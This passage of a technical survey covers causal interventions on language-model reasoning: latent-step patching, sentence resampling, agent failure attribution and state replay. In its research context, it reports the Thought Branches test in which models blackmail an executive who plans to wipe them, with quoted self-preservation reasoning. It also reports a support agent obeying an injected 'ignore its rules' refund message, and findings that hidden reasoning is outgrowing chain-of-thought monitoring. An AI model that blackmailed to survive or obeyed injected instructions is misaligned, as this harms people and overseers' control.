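Coconut's large drop on arithmetic probably overstates what the vectors contribute, since a model always trained with latent steps before its answer may do badly without them simply because it never learned to answer directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three modes: directly, after written reasoning, and after latent steps. On arithmetic, the latent mode beat the direct mode by at most 5.9 points, and in two of the four models it was slightly worse.

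The model with mixed training stages even improved when its latent steps were removed. It may have written out its reasoning instead, since its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written reasoning.

To test the content of the steps, Aswal and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a problem with a different answer, restored activations from the original run, and calculated

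recovery = 1 − D(original, patched) / D(original, unpatched)

where D measures how far two sets of next-word probabilities differ. Full recovery scores 1. On logic puzzles, restoring the latent steps had no effect, while restoring the question had a strong one. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent steps together worked well in the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. In the Llama version of Coconut it did almost nothing, even though removing the steps had cut accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. As with RoT, the model seemed to need vectors in those positions more than it needed their particular content.

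*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Removing all the latent vectors changed 10.7% of answers, but transplanting the whole sequence from another problem changed only 2.5%. Transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues describe the latent transplant as transferring a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of its shifts were towards the other problem's answer, but this is weak evidence because so few answers changed.

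### Which part of the loop carries the content

Replacing only the current hidden vector leaves the cached keys and values from earlier steps in place. Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested these parts separately. In one of their examples, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13. In another problem, 11 red balls remain after the gift. If the researchers copy the part of that run that carries the red-ball count into Alice's run, the model should add 11 to her 8 blue balls and answer 19.

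In one trained copy of CODI on GPT-2, copying the cached values from the last three or more latent positions of a run on another problem produced that problem's answer in at least 98% of cases. Copying them from only one position worked in 20% of cases, and copying only the keys or only the current hidden vector was also much less effective than copying the values from three or more positions. Overwriting the values in the middle-to-late layers with those from a random problem left the original answer unchanged in only 21% of cases. The cached values were therefore sufficient to transfer the answer and necessary to preserve it. This is stronger evidence than decoding or removal provides.

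Li and colleagues studied how an edit at one step affects later ones. They modeled the process as a structural causal model without cycles, in which each latent step is H(t) = f(earlier steps, question, noise). They set one vector to zero, recomputed the following steps, stopped at a later step, and measured the change in the probabilities of the correct answer's words. In written reasoning, the strongest effects were usually on the next step. In Coconut and CODI, they were often on steps further ahead, and in Coconut they were frequently effects of an early step on the last one.

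These measurements don't distinguish direct influence from influence that passes through the steps in between. Suppose each step affects only the next one and doubles any disturbance it receives. A disturbance of 1 at step 1 becomes 2 at step 2 and 4 at step 3. Li and colleagues' simplified graphs show only the strongest arrow from each step, so they would show an arrow from step 1 to step 3 even though the whole effect passed through step 2. Holding step 2 at its original value while disturbing step 1 would show whether step 1 also affects step 3 directly.

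The zero vector is also an unusual input. In a check on CODI, Li and colleagues compared it with five other replacements, based on averages and random noise, and the same steps remained the most sensitive. None of the six replacements came from another problem, so the check doesn't establish whether these steps are sensitive to losing the original content or to receiving an unfamiliar input.

### Steering the latent steps

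Aswal and colleagues also edited parts of vectors. They identified the directions in which a small change most affected the model's error, and multiplied each vector's component along them by factors from 0 to 100. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive component reduced accuracy while removing a random one did not, which is good evidence that the model uses the sensitive component. Amplifying sensitive and random components changed answers about equally often, so the effect of strong amplification is weak evidence of a direction's role.

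On logic puzzles, removing the sensitive component made no difference. In Coconut and the pause-token model, however, strongly amplifying it changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use latent steps to varying degrees, and that "used" and "bypassed" are too crude as categories. But a vector amplified 100-fold may influence an answer it would not affect in a normal run. Chang and colleagues' results illustrate the problem, since a small edit in the direction of the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers, more than twice as many as removing every latent vector did.

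Chang and colleagues also used edits to improve accuracy. One method moved latent vectors towards the hidden states of written reasoning, and another moved an early vector towards one from a similar solved problem. Across three models and four datasets, accuracy rose in all 120 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. They tuned the edits on one model and kept the same settings for the others, which makes overfitting less likely. However, they compared the edits only with no edit. They would need to test random edits of the same size to show that the gains depend on the directions they identified through their interpretation.

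### Why the findings differ

Differences between tasks explain part of the disagreement. Fine-tuned models can solve the logic puzzles from the question alone, so their latent steps add little. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between arithmetic and commonsense questions. Zeroing one latent step changed 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic answers in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% of commonsense answers.

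Model size probably also matters. Ding and colleagues could transfer arithmetic answers through the latent steps in models with 1 billion parameters. At 8 billion this never worked, but copying the cached question always did, and that cache was sufficient even before the first latent step. Li and colleagues also found smaller effects in stronger models. A larger model may do more of the calculation while reading the question, but the models compared were also trained differently, so size may not be the only cause.

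Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may make their latent steps unusually readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their own methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Readability varied even among models trained on written solutions. The share of correct answers with a verified solution was up to 49 percentage points lower in the Llama version of Coconut than in the GPT-2 version.

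Even the same training method can produce different mechanisms. Ding and colleagues trained three more CODI models, all with high accuracy, and repeated the test on the two layers whose cached values had mattered most. Copying those values transferred the answer in about 90% of cases in the original model, but in only 5% to 14% in the new ones. Copying the whole cache still transferred the answer in 87% to 91% of cases, but copying only the part from the question or only the part from the latent steps was not enough.

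## Written reasoning that the model reads back

Most reasoning models still write their intermediate steps in words, so their loop runs through text that a researcher can read, cut short and rewrite. Given the weights, this text determines the probabilities of the next token, so it records the computation's whole state except the random draw that selects the token. A researcher can therefore restart a run at any sentence and let the model write a different ending. Restarting Coconut's latent phase this way would be pointless, because every rerun gives the same vectors.

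### How a token reaches every later pass

Suppose a model has just written "6 × 7 =". The next token enters the loop as follows:

1. The sampling step picks "42".
2. The software adds "42" to the text and looks up its input vector.
3. The next forward pass sends this vector through the layers and adds a key and a value from each layer to the cache.
4. At every later position, attention compares the current position with all the stored keys and mixes in the values that match.

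The token "42" can influence a word 500 positions later in two ways. Attention at the later position may read the cached values at "42" directly. Or the model may have written "half of that is 21" in between, and the later word may depend only on the "21".

The cached values hold more than the word. For example, the upper layers may also record that 42 is a number of apples. But the model computes these values entirely from the text up to that point, so rerunning the model on the same text rebuilds the same cache, apart from rounding differences.

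An experimenter who changes "42" to "48" in the model's written reasoning can keep the words that follow or let the model rewrite them. Keeping them and recomputing their activations shows the effect of the change through the cache alone. Letting the model rewrite them also includes the effect through the changed text. The experimenter could also overwrite the cached values and leave the word "42" in place, which creates a combination that no text would produce.

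### Patching across many tokens

Reasoning can span thousands of tokens, and several of them may carry the same information. If a total appears in three sentences, overwriting its activations in one of them leaves two copies intact, so the total will seem not to matter.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, searched every reasoning token instead. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 32 arithmetic word problems. One prompt led it to reason in writing and another led it to answer at once. They then proceeded as follows:

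1. Take the output of one attention head at one reasoning token, and put it into the same head of the direct-answer run, just after the words "The answer is".
2. Repeat this for every reasoning token, layer and head, in a separate forward pass each time.
3. Group the tokens by part of speech, and select the three heads in each group whose patches work best.
4. Patch all the selected heads together in one pass.

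No single head changed the output much. Together, the selected heads reduced the average distance between the two runs' next-token probabilities from 0.387 to 0.242, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.693. Activations from a different problem helped less, and random activations did not help. Dura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each problem, using the same measure they reported, which favours the method. But the random activations went through a similar selection, so selection alone doesn't explain the improvement.

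Setting the selected heads to zero at every step of the written reasoning cut accuracy from 65.6% to 0%, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads cut it to 37.5%. Early damage also corrupts the text that later passes read, and some runs failed because the model never reached the phrase that introduces its answer. Zeroing heads selected for their response to random activations cut accuracy to 12.5%, so part of the drop to 0% probably comes from heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

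The method searches many source positions but only one destination, so it shows which reasoning activations can change the answer but doesn't show how one reasoning step affects the next. At about 30 seconds per token, it would also take about 33 hours to process a 4,000-token trace, even with a model this small.

A single position is sometimes enough, though. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied the whole hidden state of one reasoning token into the last position of a run without reasoning, then let the model keep writing. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of school maths problems correctly without reasoning, but for 99.5% of the problems at least one patch led to the right answer. This standard is generous, since a 150-token solution has about 2,400 combinations of token and layer to try. Most individual patches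 failed, with success rates of 34% for tokens in the first quarter of the reasoning and 22% for those in the last. When the researchers replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same magnitude, 20.7% still worked.

Patches from verbs and names often made the model write out a solution, while patches from numbers tended to produce a short answer. The verb and name patches also succeeded more often. This further complicates the result, because a successful patch may have restarted the written reasoning instead of supplying the answer.

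Information is also spread across features within a single token position. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) transferred sparse-autoencoder features between two prompts at the last token, and found useful information well beyond the features that differed most.

### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, intervene on sentences instead of activations. They studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on ten hard maths questions that it answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they used resampling:

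1. Cut the reasoning just before S and let the model write the rest 100 times.
2. Cut it just after S and do the same.
3. From the first batch, drop the runs whose new sentence means much the same as S, as judged by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. Compare the final answers of the remaining runs with those of the second batch.

The importance of S is then

importance(S) = D(answers with S replaced ‖ answers with S kept)

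where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over answers drawn from the first distribution, p and q being an answer's probability in the first and second. It is 0 when the answers are equally common in both.

One question was how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was at first heading toward an answer of 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits. In sentence 13, it began to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer. That answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110). In the resampled runs, accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13.

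Earlier studies often interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. That method misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has only begun the conversion. It also ranks calculations as the most important sentences, whereas resampling gives more weight to plans and to expressions of doubt such as "Wait". Once the model has settled on a plan, it usually repeats a calculation that the researcher deletes, so deleting the calculation changes little. The repetition also makes the ranking of calculations less certain, because if 95 of the 100 new sentences repeat the deleted one, the estimate rests on only five runs.

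Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of one sentence on another by counting how often a later sentence appears with S and without it. This gives the total effect, including influence that passes through the sentences in between. To isolate direct effects, they blocked all attention to a sentence, kept the later words fixed, and measured how the model's predictions of those words changed. In the example, this method linked the decision to recheck the 20 (sentence 12) to the point where the model identifies a conflict with 19 (sentence 43), and linked sentence 43 to the model's return to that conflict (sentence 65).

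These effects are direct only in the sense that they don't pass through changes in the text. Blocking attention to sentence 12 also changes the activations at sentence 43, which can then affect sentence 65. The two measures agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since one measures total effects and the other excludes those that pass through changes in the text.

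### Content that comes back

A model may restate an idea after a researcher has removed it, much as Ouro's later passes undid edits to a concept. Suppose a model gives answer A in 70% of runs with a certain sentence and in 40% after the sentence is removed. Removing it seems to lower A's frequency by 30 points. But suppose the model restates the content later in half of the resampled runs, and gives A in 70% of those runs and only 10% of the rest. The average is still 40%, but removing the content lowers A's frequency by 60 points. If A and its alternative are the only answers, the divergence rises from 0.19 to 0.79 when the runs that restate the content are excluded.

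This calculation assumes that the restated content raises A in those runs. Those runs might instead have taken an approach that leads to A anyway and happens to mention the content. Preventing the restatement would then leave A at 70% in that half, and the effect would be 30 points after all. A researcher can't distinguish these cases by discarding the runs with restatements, but can by resampling each restatement as it occurs, because resampling keeps those runs and changes only the restating sentence.

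*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of repeated resampling. It defines the resilience of a piece of content as the number of interventions needed before the content stops reappearing, and it computes a second importance score from runs in which the content never reappears.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the least resilient and disappeared after about one to four resamples. Removing their content changed the outcomes by a divergence of only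 0.001 to 0.003, which means the probability of blackmail changed by at most about 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

This is good evidence that the models didn't need to write about survival to blackmail someone, but much weaker evidence about their motives. The emails announcing the shutdown stay in the context no matter what the researchers resample, so a model could respond to the threat without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues don't regard the result as definitive either, because their method can't detect internal representations that never appear in the text.

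### Hand-made edits

Researchers often test written reasoning by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with ones the model had produced itself. To get the model's own sentences, they let it continue from the insertion point many times and kept continuations that expressed a particular meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried sentences from other models and from other runs of the same model.

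The model's own continuations reduced blackmail and whistleblowing by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence, while the other insertions mostly had effects near zero. The difference was smaller in the text right around the insertion. In the blackmail test, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect there, compared with 11.4% of the model's own, but similar shares changed the plan (64.7% and 67.4%). Many handwritten sentences therefore changed what the model wrote next but not what it finally did, as one would expect if the model later corrected them.

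The next-token probabilities depend only on the text, so the same words at the same point have the same effect whoever wrote them. The difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the context. A sentence the model wrote for that exact point may also contain more than the doubt it was selected for, perhaps another option, and this extra content may account for some of its larger effect.

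### Influences that no sentence mentions

Resampling can also trace an influence that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions where a hint towards a wrong answer raised that answer's frequency by more than ten percentage points, and for each they picked one run that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the first sentence of that run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint, sampled the rest 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. This resembles activation patching, with text instead of activations.

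The hinted answer usually became more common gradually. A search for a single false or decisive sentence would probably find nothing. Since the new prompt contained no hint, the influence must have come through the written reasoning. The hint also made the word "Wait" 30% less frequent, so part of its effect may be that the model reconsiders less often.

A sentence in a model's reasoning may have little effect on the answer even if it is almost always followed by the same one. In an experiment where a model screened job applications, "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but the earlier text had already determined the answer.

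### Counterfactuals with the same noise

Resampling compares averages over many runs. It can't show what one particular run would have done after an edit, because every new run also draws new noise. To answer that question, a researcher has to hold the noise fixed, and the Gumbel-max construction gives a way to do so. For each possible token k, it draws a number u(k) between 0 and 1 and selects the token with the largest score:

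score(k) = log p(k) + g(k), where g(k) = −log(−log u(k))

This selects each token k with probability p(k). The researcher then changes the text, recomputes the probabilities and reuses the values of g.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives scores of −0.31 and −0.02, so the model writes "no". If an edit raises the probability of "yes" to 0.65, the scores become −0.23 and −0.15, and the answer is still "no". If the edit raises it to 0.8, the scores become −0.02 and −0.71, and the answer changes to "yes". In general, a token can replace the original choice only if the edit multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the original choice's.

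The construction adds an assumption that researchers can't test with any amount of sampled text. With the edit that raises "yes" from 0.6 to 0.8, half of the runs that produced "no" would switch under Gumbel-max. With fresh noise, 80% of them would produce "yes". Both procedures give the same overall frequencies before and after the edit, and so the same average effect of 20 points, but these frequencies can't show which procedure correctly describes an individual run. If the software samples by Gumbel-max and saves its noise, the researcher can rerun the model with that noise. Otherwise, the researcher has to assume this form of noise and draw values that are consistent with the tokens the model chose.

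Longer texts raise another difficulty because the noise is tied to positions in the text, not to ideas. If the edited run uses three extra words, the noise that helped choose "multiply" in the original run may now help choose a comma. After the runs diverge, the shared noise no longer applies to corresponding decisions, so fixed noise is most informative about the first few tokens after an edit.

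### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

All these methods become less useful if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

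In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining. Some changes to model architecture also improve it. Unwritten reasoning is therefore likely to keep improving even in models that don't feed hidden vectors back as input.

Resampling correctly measures how much a sentence affects the answer, but a low score can be hard to interpret. If a model works out that the hexadecimal number 66666 has 19 binary digits before it writes its first sentence, it may answer 19 no matter which sentence a researcher replaces. Every sentence then scores close to zero, even though the text may look like a derivation.

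## Agents whose actions change what they see next

When a model only reads back its own words, the text and the random draws settle what it writes next. An agent also depends on files, websites and other programs, and its own actions change them. Du's two equations for an agent with memory leave this outside world implicit. With the world as a separate variable, the loop becomes:

- action(t) = π(history(t), noise(t))
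- observation(t) and world(t+1) = E(world(t), action(t), outside events(t))
- history(t+1) = U(history(t), action(t), observation(t))

Here π is the model, E is the environment, including the agent's tools, and U is the software that assembles the text for the next step. The history is everything in that text. U usually adds the latest action and observation to the end, but it may replace older parts with a summary. Notes that the agent saves to a file are part of the world, and they enter the history only when the agent opens the file again.

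In the unrolled graph, every action influences later actions by two routes, the model's history and the environment. Suppose a coding agent writes the wrong port number into a settings file at step 3. The model can read the edit in its history at later steps. The file also stays wrong, so a test at step 9 may fail even if a summary has since removed all mention of the edit.

### What a finished trajectory can't show

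Failure attribution means finding the step that made a run fail, usually by having a person or a language model read the finished trajectory and pick one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but the agent decided to make it one step earlier. A reader may guess this, but the trajectory contains only the run in which the message arrived, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done without the message.

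Collecting many trajectories doesn't solve the problem. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) analyses 9,199 runs in which an attack led an agent to act unsafely. The attack had arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of these runs, but 84.6% of the classifiable tasks delivered it that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio for service responses compared with local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show whether service responses are more dangerous.

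The labels in the Who&When benchmark may be unreliable. The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, but the people who labelled it read the logs without testing any corrections. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of its cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own error. In five, two agents shared the blame, and in seven there was no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the certain cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Newer models still often disagree with the labels. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the best model named the labelled step in 52% of the shorter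 trajectories and 39% of the longer ones.

Some failures may have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked, at every point in 596 failed runs, whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the desired result. In 66 runs, some step made this impossible. In the other 530, no step changed whether it was possible. An agent that stops before finishing would produce this pattern, and naming any step as the cause would then be a matter of convention. Simple rules based on a step's position matched the usual labels up to 96% of the time, but on the 66 runs with a verified step they scored 44%, about the same as random guessing.

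### Rerunning from a chosen step

Several methods test a suspected cause by changing something in a recorded run and letting the agent continue. Shah's Causal Agent Replay keeps all actions before step k, resamples the action at step k from the same model, and runs the agent to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how much the share of bad outcomes falls. The user can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from step k on.

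Redrawing one action also redraws everything after it. Suppose the support agent decides to pay in 40% of fresh attempts. If the researcher redraws the order lookup, bad outcomes fall from 100% to 40%, because the agent also makes the decision again. Redrawing the decision has the same effect. Redrawing the refund call has no effect, because the decision is already in the history. The researcher therefore can't use the size of the effect to distinguish the lookup from the decision. Shah instead selects the last step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, the point of commitment.

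This rule still doesn't divide responsibility between steps. In one of Shah's tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the probability of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second reduces it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The rule selects the second step, although both contributed equally. The two effects also add up to 1.61, which exceeds the total effect of 0.91. Shapley attribution averages each step's contribution over both orders and gives (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455 to each. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

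Shah validated the method only on artificial causal models like this one, where the right answer is known. In real agents, it would miss any mistake the model makes every time. If the support agent always obeyed the malicious message, redrawing its decision would change nothing, and the researcher would have to remove the message to find the cause.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace a step with a corrected version instead of a newly sampled one. A language model proposes three corrections, and the step counts as responsible for the failure if at least one of them makes the run succeed. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but executed the repaired runs only on a programming benchmark. For the other 354 repairs, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. When they checked 30 repairs by hand on each of two browsing benchmarks,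 the prediction was right in 91% and 86% of the cases they could judge.

A successful repair is also weak evidence that the original step caused the failure. The prompt used to generate corrections includes the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on one of the browsing benchmarks, so some corrections probably supplied information that the agent had never found. Taking the best of three attempts also raises the success rate by chance when reruns vary. If an unedited rerun would succeed 20% of the time, at least one of three would succeed 49% of the time.

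Ma and colleagues built DoVer for teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, gives the others instructions. A language model splits a failed run into separate attempts, names a suspected error in each, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or message at that step. DoVer then restores a checkpoint, inserts the new text and runs the rest three times. DoVer counts the suspicion as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but made little progress.

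On the easiest of three sets of research tasks, DoVer validated 35% of the suspicions and refuted 24%. On the other two, it validated 15% and 16%, and most of the rest were inconclusive, often because the agents had not carried out the edit. An activation patch always takes effect, but an agent may ignore an instruction or be unable to follow it. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent scrolled down only one screen because it had no tool for this. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three of these cases.

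Ma and colleagues also found that different edits could each rescue the same run, so a rescue doesn't identify a unique cause. They compared DoVer with two methods that give feedback at the end of a run, neither of which rescued any runs. This favours early edits over late feedback, but the comparison doesn't measure how many runs would have succeeded if the agents had resumed from the same checkpoint without an edit.

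*Who&When Pro* (2026) takes the opposite approach and makes successful runs fail. It replays a run exactly up to some step, induces an error there, lets the agent continue, and keeps the result only if the agent fails. The 12,326 failures it collected cover 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error, according to *ReCast* (2026). Because the researchers chose the faulty step, they can label it without interpreting the log.

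However, induced errors can be artificially easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that labels each step without access to the rest of the run. In the two text-based systems that record the agent's reasoning, it found 95% and 100% of the faulty steps. In one of them, the agent's reasoning disappears from the log after the error, so the last step with reasoning is nearly always the faulty one. Language models trained on these labels found at least 99.7% of the errors, but this share fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning. On another benchmark, a word-based classifier found 66% of induced errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Induced errors are therefore good evidence of how a known mistake affects a run, but a poor test of whether a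 judge can diagnose natural failures.

The damage from a mistake also depends on the rest of the run. In *VERSE* (2026), 35.7% of previously successful runs failed after a single induced fault, but the figure ranged from 0.4% for shortening the context to 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop. For the three pairs of faults tested, inducing both faults together made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault alone. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome may differ in whether the agent could have noticed the error, since a later tool call may reveal the correct information in one run but not the other.

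| Method | Held fixed | Changed | Rerun | Score | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | Actions before the step | The action, redrawn from the same model | All later steps, many times | Change in the share of bad outcomes | Artificial models with known answers |
| CausalFlow | Steps before the chosen one | The step, in three corrected versions | Later steps, or a prediction of the outcome | 1 if any version succeeds, otherwise 0 | Code tests on one benchmark, a small manual check on two others |
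| DoVer | Everything before a checkpoint | The orchestrator's plan or message | Later steps, three times | Successes, progress, and whether the agents followed the edit | Real reruns in two agent frameworks |
| Who&When Pro | A successful run up to the step | One induced error | Later steps | Whether success turns into failure | The researchers know which step they changed |

### Changing only the history

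Some explanations concern the whole history instead of one step. An agent may perform badly late in a run because the history is long, because it is full of mistakes, or because the agent trusts its own earlier statements too much. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose to freeze the world at an intermediate point, change only the history, and let the same agent continue from each version. They distinguish four kinds of change:

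1. A healed history corrects the errors in the text, or replaces it with an error-free version.
2. A provenance swap keeps the wording and attributes it to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent.
3. A placebo history has the same length but contains harmless or idealised material.
4. A counterfactual injection adds an error, an outdated value or a summary that wasn't there.

If a harmless history of the same length reduces performance as much as the real one, length is the better explanation. If correcting the errors in the history improves performance and the harmless history doesn't reduce it, the errors matter more. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment with eight versions of the history to separate these explanations, but haven't run it. Other researchers have tried each kind of change on its own. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, replacing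 past rounds of a repeated social dilemma with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used a provenance swap, which changes where a claim appears to come from. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's own reasoning and asked the agent to check its work. In other versions, they put the identical claim in a user message, a tool response or a memory block. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In 10 combinations, the most effective outside source raised the share of answers that explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the increase was 17 points, which could be due to chance.

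These figures overstate the effect of the source alone, because only the outside versions repeat the claim. Comparisons between two outside sources avoid this problem. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim in 3% of cases when it came from a tool and 87% when it came from memory, so the label can matter a great deal. But the effect varied between models and was often small in the two open models trained to reason at length. The study also measured whether the agent named the error. Agents often reached the right answer without mentioning it, so a change in this measure may not mean a change in task success.

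### When the world has changed too

A mistake may have changed the world as well as the history. In the example of the wrong port number, a researcher can remove the mistake from the history, correct the file, or do both. Suppose the agent then succeeds at these rates:

| | File still wrong | File corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the history | 40% | 60% |
| Mistake removed from the history | 45% | 80% |

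Removing the mistake from the history alone raises success from 40% to 45%. This is a direct effect of what the agent reads, measured with the file left damaged. The total effect of the mistake also includes the damage to the file, and undoing both raises success to 80%. A researcher can measure the total effect by correcting both the history and the file, or by going back to before step 3 and preventing the mistake. The size of the direct effect depends on the state of the file, since the same change to the history raises success by 20 points, rather than 5, once the file is correct.

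Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that correcting an agent's mistake only in its history can create a situation that would never otherwise occur. For example, the agent might read that it entered the right port number while the file still contains the wrong one. If the agent then fails, the contradiction may be the cause.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's earlier work affects its later work. Agents tried to fix series of three to five related bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each bug started from code that contained the official fixes for the earlier ones. When the code contained the agent's own earlier fixes instead, they fixed 36.5% if they began each bug with a new conversation and 36.9% if they kept the old one. These figures are averages over seven models and three ways of managing the context.

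The average drop of 22.4 points understates the damage, because the first bug in each series starts from the same code in every mode. If the agents solved those first bugs equally often in every mode, the drop on the other 204 of the 304 bugs was about 33 points. Some of the drop came from unnecessary edits. In one case, the official fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three others. A later bug involved two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed.

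These results are strong evidence that the changes agents make to the code hurt their later performance. They are weaker evidence that the conversation history doesn't matter, because an agent that remembers the conversation also writes different fixes. The second and third modes therefore differ in both code and history, and a benefit from one difference could hide harm from the other. To isolate the effect of the history, a researcher would have to give both agents the same code at each bug.

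### Whether a restored state is the same state

All these experiments assume that the restored run starts in the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. They had a fixed program choose the actions to rule out variation from a language model. They saved each state, restored it, and confirmed with a digital fingerprint that the copy was identical. They then compared the restored run with the original run's continuation.

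The original and restored runs diverged in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved state didn't include the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Suppose the stream begins 0.40, 0.72, 0.03, 0.81, and a call fails if its number is below 0.05. The original run has used two numbers before the snapshot, so its next call gets 0.03 and fails. The restored run starts the stream again from the same seed, so its next call gets 0.40 and succeeds.

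Comparing restored copies with one another, a common check, would have missed the problem, because all five copies restarted the stream at the same place and agreed in all 24 states. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the stream, every copy matched the original run. Comparing outcomes would also have missed the divergence, because the program kept retrying failed calls and the final grade was the same in every run even before this correction. Whether such differences change the behaviour of an agent with a real language model is still unknown.

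Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish a replay certificate, which measures how often unedited restored runs agree with the original. The required level of agreement depends on the claim. If researchers want to know what one particular run would have done after an edit, an unedited rerun must reproduce that run exactly. For average effects, the restored runs need only have the same distribution of outcomes as unrestored ones. None of the earlier methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow, DoVer and Who&When Pro, reports such a measurement.

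Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee that a run can be reproduced. In one environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a database by copying its file back, but the software silently kept using an old version held in memory. They also sent a hosted language model four pairs of identical requests with the same seed, and the two answers differed in every pair, while a model they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) point out that some states can't be restored from the text because outside services change and some actions can't be undone. For example, a researcher who restores a test copy of a mailbox still can't unsend an email.

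### How many reruns a comparison needs

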